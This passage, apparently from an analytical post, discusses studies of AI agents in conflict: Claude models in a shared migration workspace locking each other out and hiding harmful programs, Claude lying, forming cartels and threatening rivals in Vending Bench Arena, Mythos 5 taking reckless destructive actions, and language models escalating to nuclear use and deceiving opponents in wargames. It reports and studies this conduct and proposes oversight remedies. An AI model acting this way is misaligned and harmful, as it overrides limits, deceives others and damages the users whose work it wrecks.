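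In the migration experiment, Mythos 5 was the model that nearly always reached a truce. Its agents eventually recognised one another as agents with their own instructions. If they had blamed a filter instead, they would have had nobody to negotiate with. The difference could have other causes, since the card also covers earlier versions of the model and the two tasks have little in common. Even so, the difference is a reason not to expect a 98% truce rate wherever copies of Mythos 5 interfere with one another.

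Anthropic observed only one instance of this and calls the behaviour very rare. Its monitoring of internal use found the most common kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and turf wars were rarer still. That is reassuring about Mythos 5 in general, but it doesn't show how often agents fight when they share a workspace by mistake, because most responses come from other situations. The card also doesn't give the number of agents in each directory, so it's unclear whether pairs fought less than larger groups.

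### Why the agents fought

Anthropic suspects that two things determine whether agents can end a conflict like this by themselves. The first is whether a model considers what the others are thinking and how they will react. Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals and kept escalating to carry out their own instructions. The second is whether a model has the judgement to stop and ask a person when a situation is ambiguous. An agent independent enough to work for hours without help can also continue when it should ask.

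The agents' recorded reasoning only partly supports the first explanation. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program look like the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. This required predicting how a rival's software would react, but the agent did not consider that the rival might have a legitimate task. Mythos Preview did consider that its rivals might be real colleagues, and it still thought about locking them out. A model can therefore predict others well without letting their interests stop it.

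Anderson puts more weight on overeagerness. As companies train agents more aggressively to finish their tasks, he expects ever smaller mistakes to cause surprising conflicts, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate. The system card gives this some support, reporting that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 does. In some cases, measurements of the model's internal activity suggest that it is aware it is doing something it shouldn't. If so, better understanding alone wouldn't have prevented those actions.

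Anderson also describes Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out of Opus 4.8. Yet Opus 4.8 still hid harmful programs from its rivals in the migration experiment. A turf war can therefore occur without that training, though it might still require a more general pressure to finish tasks.

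Training might also be part of why the Go and TypeScript agents conceded. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models, as OpenAI does, to work under an orchestrator, a program or model that hands out tasks, and he warns that such training can make models deferential. Anthropic calls the contests emergent, meaning that nobody told the agents to hold them, but training could still have influenced the agents' behavior.

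*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes the conflict to the lack of an orchestrator with real authority rather than to the agents themselves. Such an orchestrator could have chosen one language before the agents started, leaving them nothing to fight about. The post contrasts this role with the "chief executive" in Anthropic's game-building experiment, which could not cancel work or control budgets. It recommends four kinds of rule that agents can't change by negotiation: limits on resources, conditions for stopping and calling a human, restricted permissions, and an independent check that the user got what they asked for.

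Restricted permissions would have prevented most lockouts, but the three agents would still have had contradictory instructions. A rule that halted work after, say, the third reinstallation would have caught the conflict early, whether or not the agents understood it. An independent check would not have affected the fighting, but it would have shown two of the three users that their request had failed. In the shared workspace, the simplest remedy was to give each agent its own directory.

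No one has tried any of this on the migration task, so the explanations remain hard to tell apart. Researchers could tell the agents at the start that two colleagues had different instructions. If the older models then asked for help instead of fighting, ignorance of those instructions would have been the main problem. If they locked the others out anyway, Anderson's explanation would look stronger. Researchers could also remove only the administrator rights and see whether the agents still tried to use as much force as they could.

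### Model-run states in a crisis

In the migration experiment, the worst an agent could do was wreck the others' work or shut them out. Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated states, where the options include nuclear war.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of escalation among language-model agents. Eight imaginary nations, each controlled by a copy of the same model, chose their actions at the same time on each of 14 simulated days. Their options included negotiating, building up their forces, launching cyberattacks, invading and using nuclear weapons. A separate model described the consequences. The study compared five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

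All five models escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons. Some models justified their choices by citing deterrence or the advantage of striking first. The most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 that hadn't had the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is better evidence that models can escalate this way than of how a current model would behave.

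The study also can't show whether having eight nations made escalation worse. In Richardson's model, if each nation reacts in full to all seven others, escalation can run away with reactions only one-seventh as strong as two nations would need. But the nations in the study might have divided their attention, or escalated for reasons largely unrelated to what the others did. Running the same models and scenarios with two nations would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

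*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a later study, suggests that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. Elbaum and Panter added two simple, non-technical interventions to an existing wargame design and substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. The result shows that a model's escalation in one setup isn't a fixed trait. It is weaker evidence that the models would be safe in a real crisis, where nobody can rerun events to find out whether the intervention worked.

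In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in crisis games. Each game had only two players. Before acting, each player assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It could also announce one intention and carry out another.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to give in or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied. They tried to deceive each other and reasoned at length about what the other believed, so these conflicts didn't come from a simple failure to think about the opponent. Anthropic's explanation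 for its older models therefore probably doesn't apply to every kind of escalation.

In Payne's two-sided games, GPT-5.2 was restrained when play was open-ended but became much more aggressive when it knew the game would end at a fixed point. A deadline can have a similar effect in a three-way duel between perfect shots, where somebody always shoots if everyone knows which round is last.

The percentages are imprecise because there were only 21 games, and comparisons between particular models rest on only a few games each. The models also had only the prompt's information about the crisis and nothing real to lose, whereas a human leader has advisers, allies and a population that would suffer the consequences. The games are therefore weak evidence about what a government using these models would do, but they show that two capable models can escalate a long way without a third party to provoke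 them.

Nuclear use was rare with eight nations in Rivera and colleagues' study and almost universal with two in Payne's. These results don't show that having more parties makes nuclear war less likely, because the studies also used different models, scenarios, rules and lists of actions. Payne's study began with a confrontation between two nuclear powers, whereas one of Rivera and colleagues' scenarios began with no crisis.

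Neither study varied the number of states. A natural next step would be to add a third player to Payne's games. Nuclear weapons were already used in 95% of those games, which leaves almost no room for an increase, so the timing of the first nuclear strike or the share of games that reach an all-out attack would be a more informative measure. The rules would also have to let the third state join one side, mediate or stay out, because if it could only fight, the experiment couldn't test whether it would have calmed the other two.
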